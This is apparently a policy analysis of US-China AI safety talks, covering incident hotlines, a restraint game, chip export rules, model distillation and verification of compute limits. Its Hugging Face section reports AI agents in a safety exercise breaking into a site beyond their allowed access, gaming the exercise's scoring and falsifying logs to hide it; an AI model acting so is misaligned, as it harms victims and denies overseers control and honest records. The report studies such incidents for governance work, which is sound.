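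The United States has shared nuclear safety technology with an enemy before. In the early 1960s, it explained to the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. This worked because the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets. Frontier models are too complex for this approach, so American and Chinese officials would probably have to share general principles instead of designs.

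The experts who advise on the dialogue mostly recommend starting small. Xiao considers child protection, jobs and education the least sensitive subjects, and so an easy way to show goodwill. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* proposes a working group that starts with information sharing that demands little of either side and takes on more ambitious work later. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels because they would not constrain American developers, but warns against letting the talks move towards enforceable limits. Almost everything in this section is compatible even with this sceptical view.

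### Could a channel have handled the Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. Both companies were American, so nobody had to call Beijing, but a call might have been necessary if the agents had broken into ModelScope, a similar Chinese site run by Alibaba.

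| Date | What happened | What each government could have known if the target had been Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack the site | Beijing might see a large, concealed intrusion from American servers; Washington knows nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Beijing can ask Washington about it |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | Washington can say that it was probably an accident |
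| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | Beijing can compare the American explanation with an independent one |

The July dates, which come from *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage of it, show that the victim knew about the attack at least four days before the company responsible did. Bessent has stressed prompt warnings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In this case, Washington would have had no warning to give for nine days. The first message would have had to be a question from Beijing, so the channel has to carry questions as well as warnings.

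Asking Washington about the intrusion would not be easy. Alibaba would report it to the Cyberspace Administration or the police, whose investigators would find hundreds of coordinated intruders and altered logs. They could reasonably suspect American intelligence. If they asked, they would tell a possible attacker that they had discovered the attack. Some officials would surely prefer to keep watching the intruders, or to retaliate.

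The official in Washington receiving the question would have to find out whose agents they were. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its main AI companies to report serious incidents, and then technical staff to run the channel. Without such rules, the American official would have to call each company and hope for a quick and honest answer. Neither government has published deadlines for answering questions. A workable rule might allow an hour to acknowledge a question and a day to ask the leading companies, followed by daily updates until there is an answer.

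The governments would also need to agree on which incidents to report. Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, reports that before the September summit Bessent mentioned rogue agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to a website in either country could be enough to warrant a report. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face intrusion would meet Triolo's threshold but possibly not Chan's. A low threshold would give officials practice on minor cases, but companies would have to admit a larger number of embarrassing failures.

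### How would Beijing tell an accident from an attack?

An attacker would also claim that it was an accident, so Beijing would need some evidence.

The agents' behaviour would be the first clue. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face case and found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the exercise's scoring system worked. A spy would more likely have looked for private data or a way to get back in later. But an investigator at ModelScope would see only what the agents did on that site, and might not realise that they were trying to learn about a scoring system somewhere else.

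OpenAI's records would be more convincing. They would include the agents' instructions and the more than 70,000 messages and files that METR says the agents exchanged. Chinese investigators could compare the times and accounts with their own logs, or with whatever parts of those logs the agents had left intact. OpenAI would be reluctant to hand over everything, because the messages could reveal how it trains its models and what those models can do. It could start with the times, network addresses and software flaws involved, which Alibaba would need anyway to repair its site.

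Washington could also announce exactly when the company would shut the agents down. If the intrusion stopped at that moment, Beijing would know that the Americans had found the right agents and could control them, but not that the attack had been an accident, since a deliberate attacker could also stop at an announced time.

None of this would be conclusive within a few days, and METR's report appeared more than six weeks after the attack began. An explanation would be easier to believe if the same American office had already reported smaller failures and those reports had turned out to be true. The governments should therefore use the channel for minor incidents before a serious one occurs.

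### Would anyone answer?

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow ordinary diplomacy was. During the crisis, the Soviet ambassador in Washington relied on a messenger to take his telegrams to the Western Union office (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the Six-Day War of 1967, Washington used the hotline to explain why American aircraft were flying towards the scene. An AI channel would similarly let each side explain an ambiguous event before the other misreads it.

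American officials have had less success reaching Chinese officials by phone. Kurt Campbell, then Biden's senior adviser on the region, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used an existing hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China refused and later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

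The two governments had a working telephone line in 2023, but Beijing refused to talk to a government that had offended it, while Washington wanted to talk because relations were bad. A serious AI incident that looks like an attack would put the channel under the same strain. Technical contacts might be more willing to answer if they only exchanged facts and left blame for later, as Qi Haotian suggests for a military hotline.

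Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a permanent forum that meets regularly. It would be modeled partly on the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that such arrangements can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow, and both sides see some value in them. Regular meetings would also let the people who handle calls between the two sides get to know each other.

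The maritime agreement is an imperfect model, though, because China suspended its meetings in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in 2024. A government would be less tempted to suspend a low-profile link between computer emergency teams in protest than a dialogue between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. But the link's staff would have less access to leaders, which would be dangerous in the most serious incidents. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both presidents quickly. The channel therefore needs technical staff for ordinary questions and a fast way to pass the most serious ones to leaders.

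### Who knows enough, and who can decide?

Asia Society's mid-2026 analysis of the two bureaucracies describes an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know most about testing frontier models have little power over them, while the powerful agencies know less about the models. Asia Society argues that this could stop a dialogue from producing results even when both presidents want it to succeed. Its main example is the 2024 Geneva meeting, which diplomats and White House staff ran without the bodies that understood or controlled frontier models. Xiao used the same term in September, so this view has some support in Beijing too.

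The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, through voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, but it can only make recommendations.

CAISI's political position is also weak. In April 2026, the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced him. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. Meanwhile, export control officials used their legal powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. CAISI, which had the expertise, and the export control officials, who had the authority, worked in separate offices of the Commerce Department.

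The executive order of 2 June 2026 narrows the gap in cybersecurity, where it provides for a classified benchmark. The national security agencies are to work with CAISI on the tests, and developers of the most capable models may give the government access for up to 30 days before release. This brings the security agencies closer to the technology, but companies can still refuse access, and the order largely leaves out biology and loss of control. The order could also make talks with China harder, because the National Security Agency will know a great deal about what the models can do but, as an intelligence agency, is unlikely to take part in early talks.

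In a more encouraging example, the US Energy Department's nuclear specialists, who test models in a classified setting, have helped Anthropic build a filter that detects dangerous nuclear questions. Other American developers can learn the method without learning the secrets behind it. The US and Chinese governments could try something similar, although Washington would be far more cautious about sharing such a method with Beijing than with American developers.

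In China, the Cyberspace Administration can block a chatbot's release, but its expertise is mainly in content and data. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) includes many of the country's best testers but has no authority. Asia Society found no sign that Chinese institutes test models in secret with the security services, as American experts do, or work as closely with AI companies as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does.

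The two governments have since put Bessent and He in charge of the dialogue, but have not publicly named the technical bodies that will support them. Responsibility for AI policy in Washington has also changed again. The White House cyber office, which had tried to take the lead on frontier models, has lost its director, and Jay Clayton now coordinates AI policy while also running national intelligence. A Chinese technical institute might hesitate to share its test methods with an office under an intelligence chief.

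The table suggests which bodies could supply the expertise for each subject. Neither government has agreed to these pairings.

| Subject | American side | Chinese side | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing methods | CAISI | CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory | A government office would face institutes that cannot commit a ministry |
| Biological misuse | CAISI, Energy Department | Shanghai AI Laboratory | China has no known classified testing of this kind |
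| Cyber misuse | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Cyberspace Administration, Ministry of Public Security | Each side suspects the other of attacks |
| Loss of control | CAISI, AI companies | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Companies hold much of the evidence |
| Nuclear command | State Department, Pentagon | Foreign ministry, People's Liberation Army | Trade officials lead the dialogue |

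Asia Society expects one or two years of work before the two countries have a durable arrangement, with expert bodies talking to each other under political supervision. It suggests watching whether Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joins the Chinese delegation. His presence would suggest that Beijing wants a technical discussion, and including CAISI staff in the American delegation would suggest that Washington does too.

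### What can scientists do without their governments?

Scientists from the two countries have talked about severe AI risks for longer than their governments have, and in more detail. At the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at Ditchley Park in England, they called for coordinated global action. In Beijing in 2024, they proposed red lines, including AI that copies itself without permission and AI that deceives regulators. They then discussed verification in Venice. The Chinese signatories include Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. These meetings have given officials a list of subjects that prominent scientists on both sides already accept.

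Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes a less public channel, five years of meetings with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy on AI in national security. Private foundations funded the meetings, which took place in neutral countries. American AI safety researchers have also co-written more papers with researchers in China since 2017 than with those in any other foreign country, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign authors.

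The Singapore Consensus is the broadest of these efforts. It came from a meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, days after Trump's visit to Beijing, and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. The participants agreed on research priorities such as tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and shared reporting of serious cyber incidents. They also set out ten principles for managing AI agents, including that people should be able to trace and interrupt an agent's actions.

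Casper and Mindermann say that countries often have a common interest in safety research, and cite Bucknall's paper for this. Bucknall and Siddiqui also contributed to the Consensus, so the Consensus shows that more people support their argument but is not independent evidence for it. All the contributors spoke for themselves, not for their employers.

The list of contributors includes two people from CAICT, several from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes, but nobody representing a US government body. Asia Society also reports that American officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community. Chinese government-affiliated experts therefore know their British and Japanese counterparts better than they know the Americans with whom they may soon have to compare tests.

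As Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argues, unofficial talks are no substitute for direct contact between governments, even if that contact is modest at first. But officials can attend unofficial meetings in a private capacity, an arrangement known as Track 1.5. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) recommends this arrangement and proposes that American national laboratories help run the talks. Camp and Bachman work at one of these laboratories, Sandia, so they have an interest in the proposal. Still, the US could send a few CAISI testers to the next exchange in Singapore without an agreement with Beijing, and they could meet the people from CAICT there.

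## Would both sides gain from restraint, and what stands in the way?

The United States and China could both be safer if they held back their most capable AI models until they knew how to control them. Each would agree to this only if it expected the other to hold back as well, and during 2026 each gave the other reasons to doubt that it would. The cooperation they have discussed so far mostly doesn't require this trust, because governments can report incidents or compare test methods without slowing their companies down.

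### A game with two players

Suppose each country can either restrain its AI companies, for example by forbidding them to train a larger model until the current one has passed a safety test, or let them race. In this example, which uses invented numbers, each country gets a payoff of 4 if both restrain but only 2 if both race, because neither gets ahead and both run more risk. Camp and Bachman describe the fear that governments and companies in an arms race will cut corners on safety. A country that restrains alone falls behind and gets 0. The result depends on how much a country would get by racing alone.

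| Payoffs (US first, China second) | China restrains | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US restrains | 4, 4 | 0, and 3 or 5 |
| US races | 3 or 5, and 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, both racing at 2 and restraining alone at 0. Racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint because the leader gains an advantage but still faces the dangers of its own models. If the US thinks China will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 4p to the US on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice when p is above two thirds. At 60 per cent, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6. Two governments that both want restraint could therefore race because each is too unsure of the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

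Now suppose racing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the winner would gain a lasting military advantage. The expected value of racing is then 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from restraint however sure the US is that China will hold back. Friendlier relations can't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because a country that trusts its rival completely still does better by racing.

The chance of getting caught can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose the other country detects cheating with probability d and then starts racing too, which cuts the cheat's payoff from 5 to 2. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − d) + 2d, or 5 − 3d, on average. This falls to 4, the payoff from keeping the agreement, when d reaches one third. At or above that probability, neither country gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps.

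One third is only the minimum, though, and at that level each country would still need to be certain that the other would show restraint. Better detection deters cheating and protects a country that keeps its word. If d is two thirds, cheating yields only 3 on average, and a country that restrains alone can expect about 1.3 instead of 0, because it will usually find out in time to start racing. Restraint is then worthwhile once p is above 40 per cent.

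The game treats the two countries as equals, but a freeze would suit the US better because it is ahead. The game also treats each country as a single player. A real government has to control competing companies and its own agencies, and a US-China agreement would not bind companies elsewhere. Real governments also choose repeatedly, which makes restraint easier because they can begin with a small restriction and watch what the other does. This helps less if one of them expects to win a decisive lead before the other can respond.

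### Which payoffs do the two sides believe in?

American officials mostly talk as if the payoff from racing alone were 5. Bessent has warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race (The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*). On this view, the payoff from being the only side to show restraint would be far below 0. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, argued in July that the US could not risk slowing down through excessive regulation (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The American technology executives who want to pace AI development presumably have payoffs closer to 3 in mind, since they want others to slow down with them.

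Chinese views differ just as much. The foreign ministry dismissed the executives' calls as "fear-mongering", questioning whether mutual restraint is much better than mutual racing. The CICIR researchers who fear nuclear and financial crises must think that it is. Qi Haotian of Peking University expects neither country to give up an advantage in military AI, so his view is closer to the prisoner's dilemma.

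To change their minds, someone who believes the payoff is 3 would need reassurance about the other country, and someone who believes it is 5 would need a good chance of catching cheats. An official who thinks the danger is exaggerated would instead need evidence about the risk itself, which is a reason to begin with incident reports and test methods even if they restrain nobody.

### Chips in third countries

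US export controls had already stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but did not clearly stop them from renting the same chips in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia. The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere that gives companies with Chinese owners access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Companies use far more than that to train a frontier model.

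The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

China could lose a lot of computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, gives these figures. The actual loss depends on enforcement, and possibly on the courts. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*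 (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, and that the department supported a bill to give it the power it now claims.

Beijing answered within a day. The commerce ministry said the rule went against the consensus between the two presidents, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*). Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "a typical act of economic coercion" that suppresses China's high-tech industries (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chip*). He also repeated Xi's complaint about "overstretching" national security.

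Beijing's next step was milder. On 24 November, it extended until 27 January 2027 its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, as Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports. Bloomberg noted that China could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension lapse. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute apart from the trade truce, but "retains a re-escalation switch" if Washington goes further. The day after the extension, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods.

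In the game, chip controls would let Washington trust China a little more, because a China with less computing power would gain less by secretly breaking an agreement. But Beijing will not see the controls as a sign that the US is about to hold back, because they leave American companies free to train whatever they like. Washington could in theory offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese restraint. It has not done so, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said after the September talks that export controls weren't on the agenda for AI. The two governments have thus left out of their AI talks the subject on which China most wants something from the US.

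### Copied models

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. In a memo of 23 April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused groups based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, through tens of thousands of disguised accounts (Eadicicco (2026), in *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*, for CNN).

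In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI followed with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and described copying as the core of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. They also wrote that the Chinese government "likely" knew about the copying, a weaker claim than that it ordered the copying.

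The charge of copying is credible, since OpenAI and Anthropic, which can see how customers use their models, had made similar accusations in February. The claim that copying is the core of Chinese AI is harder to accept, partly because some of the agencies' dates don't fit. They say DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so the agencies must mean later updates or have made a mistake. They also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5. Fable 5 was new in June 2026 and offline for much of that month, and Moonshot was showing K3 in Shanghai by 17 July. A company can add such data late in training, but a few weeks is very little time to build a model around it.

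The Chinese embassy told CNN that China's progress comes from its own effort and from international cooperation. Beijing has called the charges groundless and promised to retaliate if Washington targets Chinese AI companies. NDTV reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, has described Kimi as a genuinely capable model.

Americans often cite Chinese copying as a reason not to slow down. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) calls this freeriding, the economist's term for enjoying a benefit that others pay for. But free-riders depend on the people who provide the benefit. If copying is as important as the agencies say, Chinese companies would catch up with the best current American models during an American pause and then slow down too, because they would have nothing better to copy. The US would lose its lead but would not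 fall far behind. If Chinese companies could keep advancing on their own, a pause would set the US back further, but then copying must matter less than the agencies say.

The agencies' advice may also complicate talks on testing. They recommend that American companies subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers. This is a reasonable defence, but a Chinese laboratory testing an American model for dangerous behaviour could no longer be sure that the answers it received were unaltered.

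### The June order and open-weight models

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

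Officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would halt almost all new releases. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks.

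The episode is the best evidence so far that the US government can restrain a leading American company when it wants to. It does little to show a settled policy, because officials acted under export control law, gave the company no written details and changed their minds within three weeks. They also treated Americans and foreigners differently, so an official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the US government cared much more about who has powerful AI than about whether anyone should have it.

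Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because it ran the model on computers it controlled. Moonshot could not do the same with Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that anyone can download (Shen 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). An agreement that let developers fix problems after release would therefore suit most leading American companies but do little about problems in open-weight models. Requiring thorough tests before release would cover those models too, but it would delay the products with which Chinese companies win customers abroad.

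Some of those customers are American, including the maker of the programming tool Cursor, which built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. American customers give Chinese developers another reason to keep publishing their models, but American politicians may also object more as a result. Kratsios has linked open models to copying, writing that "there is nothing open about supposedly open models" made by exploiting American ones (The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*). Meanwhile, the US government's November chip rule removed a never-enforced Biden-era control on exporting model weights.

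### How far behind is China?

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields and found that it was about eight months behind the leading American models and that the gap was widening. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda and points to a private index by Artificial Analysis, on which the gap has stayed about the same. On cyber tasks, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap was narrowing. The best Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

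Kimi K3's launch in July made it harder to judge how far China is behind the US. The model reached first place on Arena's coding leaderboard within hours, and analysts told the South China Morning Post that it could narrow the gap with the US within "weeks". A few days later, the same newspaper reported that K3 had scored 32.2 per cent in a British-American test of cyberattack ability, while the best American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A model can be excellent at writing programs and much weaker at breaking into them, so no single number of months describes the gap. All the estimates also date from July 2026 or earlier, and companies in both countries have released new models since.

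As the American lead in AI narrows, restraint becomes harder for Washington to accept but easier for Beijing. If American companies are eight months ahead and pause for three, they keep a lead of five months, provided that Chinese companies don't speed up. If they are only four months ahead, they keep a lead of one month. A joint freeze would fix China in second place, which looks worse to Beijing the further behind China is.

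### Politics at home

WilmerHale sees signs that agencies in Trump's government are split over the November rule on technology exports to China.

Congress may be less accommodating. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for strict controls on high-end chips when the new Congress meets in January, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Trump has two years left in office, so even if Chinese leaders believe what he says about AI, they could doubt that an agreement would outlast his presidency.

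Xi also has domestic reasons to want calm. A Party congress in 2027 is widely expected to give him a fourth term, and he is still purging the leadership. The authorities opened an investigation into another Politburo member on 24 November, the same day they extended the mineral suspension. Bloomberg presents the congress as an incentive for stable relations with Washington. This incentive helps explain why Beijing did not retaliate over chips, but it is a weaker reason to accept limits on Chinese AI, because rivals could portray them as a concession to American pressure.

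### Is Beijing stalling?

Sceptics in the US and Taiwan argue that China uses talks to put off American restrictions while its companies catch up. Kuo Yu-jen of National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan says the Party's aim at the 2026 summits was to keep talking and drag things out. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, says China has learned to keep its promises step by step so that it still has something to withhold. Both remarks are second-hand, from HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026), a partly AI-written digest of other outlets' reports. According to the same article, China is on track to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026 but has bought only a fraction of the other farm goods.

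There is also some evidence that summits delay American measures. People familiar with the matter told reporters in September that Washington had postponed announcing new tariffs until after that month's talks. It announced them only on 25 November, after the Shenzhen meeting had also ended.

The record on AI is different. The US security agencies published their accusations about copying in the same month as the Washington summit, and the chip rule took effect on the day that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. If Beijing hoped that a dialogue on AI would hold off controls on AI chips, it did not. The summits may have delayed the rule, which National Law Review calls "long-awaited", but disagreement within the US government would explain the delay at least as well.

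The sceptics' argument is strongest against a bargain in which Washington suspends controls first and waits for China to deliver. It is much weaker against the current dialogue, because the US has given up no controls for it. The Americans also proposed the incident channel, so they evidently expect to gain from it even if China is stalling.

### Is Washington using safety to stay ahead?

Many Chinese officials and scholars have the opposite suspicion, that Americans talk about the dangers of AI to hold China back. They can point out that Bessent had a part in both the talks and the chip rule, and that the Americans who want to pace AI development run the leading companies, whose position a general slowdown would protect. Xi's remarks about national security and Cai Cuihong's worry that governments will use safety as an excuse for restrictions both come from this suspicion.

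But if the Trump administration wanted to use safety rules to preserve the US lead, it would presumably be asking China to accept some. Instead, it has treated such rules as a threat to that lead. The Commerce Department justifies the chip controls as a way to stop foreign actors from using American computing power to threaten US national security, not as an AI safety measure. And the June order hurt an American company and its American customers.

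This answers the charge of hypocrisy better than it answers Beijing's underlying complaint that all the restraint so far has been China's. Washington restricts what Chinese companies can do with American technology but places no comparable limit on its own companies. A binding limit on American developers would answer that complaint. In its statement on the June order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Such a law would apply to American companies first, so Chinese officials would find it much harder to describe as containment.

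## How could each side check that the other keeps an agreement?

The United States and China can already find each other's largest data centres from space, and could count the chips inside if allowed in. They could not yet confirm what the chips are computing, because most of the tools for that are still proposals. The modest steps the two governments have agreed on depend little on this kind of check, but any limit on training would depend on it heavily.

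### Which promises need checking?

A warning line needs almost no verification. If the United States fails to report an incident, China is roughly where it would have been without the line, and it may still hear about the incident from the victim or the press. An exchange of test methods needs only slightly more verification, because the side that receives a method can try it out. That side can't tell whether the other has held back a better method, but it loses little if so.

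A promise to test models before release would require more checking, because each government would want to know that the tests took place and that the company released the model it had tested. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board says verification should confirm, among other things, that safety testing was done properly, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*. A limit on training is the hardest of these promises to rely on. A country that complies while the other cheats could fall behind for years, so it would have to detect the cheating early.

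Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, estimated which kinds of agreement states could verify.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate possible misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
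| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Harack and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers will be able to train one model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. But their conclusion that data centres could be checked still depends on governments paying for years of development.

### What tools are there?

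Researchers don't expect any single method to be enough. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, some of which a country can use without the other's permission. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks that would cover one another's gaps. The table groups the main tools.

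| Tool | What it detects | What it exposes | Does it exist? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images and power data | Large data centres | Little beyond location and size | Yes |
| Chip accounting | Chips missing from declared sites | Who owns how much computing power | Partly; there is no shared register |
| Records of computation with spot checks | Forbidden work on known chips | Code, data and models, unless a secure site does the checking | Not in a form that two rivals could trust |
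| On-site inspection | False chip counts, removed equipment | Layout, equipment and staff | Could start at once, with permission |
| On-chip mechanisms | A chip's location, later perhaps its work | Location, and possibly a way in for an attacker | Location partly, work not yet |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any breach that staff know about | Trade secrets, and the staff themselves | Yes, in other fields |

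The studies agree on most of this, but they are not fully independent. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Baker and Harack reports. Aaron Scher of MIRI contributed to the Harack report and co-wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

### Finding a large training run

Suppose the two countries ban training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. An advanced AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in training it reaches perhaps 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds on a single chip. To finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a developer would need about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 45 megawatts.

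A site of that size is easy to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly because these need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. They assume that each chip draws about 1 kilowatt, and at that rate the run would still draw 32 megawatts. Smaller data centres are harder to identify. Those with about 1,000 chips use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and hotels, and a hundred chips fit into a 12-metre container.

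The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all of those below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records are of limited help because cryptocurrency mines and some factories also use a lot of power around the clock.

A government could also hide a data centre. Wasil and colleagues mention building it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water, or putting it inside a power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with as many as 100,000 chips, though they think a site that large would be difficult to hide.

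### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all the processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced production machines. Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory, follow it to a declared data centre and count it again there.

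The chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for. That is enough for about 30 simultaneous runs like the one above, although the missing chips are unlikely to all be in one country, let alone one building.

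A register would also have to include the chips that China makes itself. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as they tried to build their own supply, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If that supply grows, Washington would learn less from American sales records and would need more access to Chinese factories.

### Checking what the chips did

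A chip count doesn't show whether a company is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. For this, Scher and Thiergart propose a kind of bookkeeping:

1. The company records what each chip did and for how long.
2. The other side picks some of the records at random.
3. Technicians run part of the recorded work again in a secure data centre and compare the results.
4. Inspectors add up the hours they can account for, and work out whether the rest would be enough for a forbidden run.

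Checking a small random sample of records can be enough to find false ones. If 5 per cent of a company's records are false, one picked at random has a 0.95 probability of being true, and the probability that 60 are all true is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.05. Checking 60 records therefore finds at least one false one about 95 per cent of the time, whether the company keeps ten thousand records or ten million.

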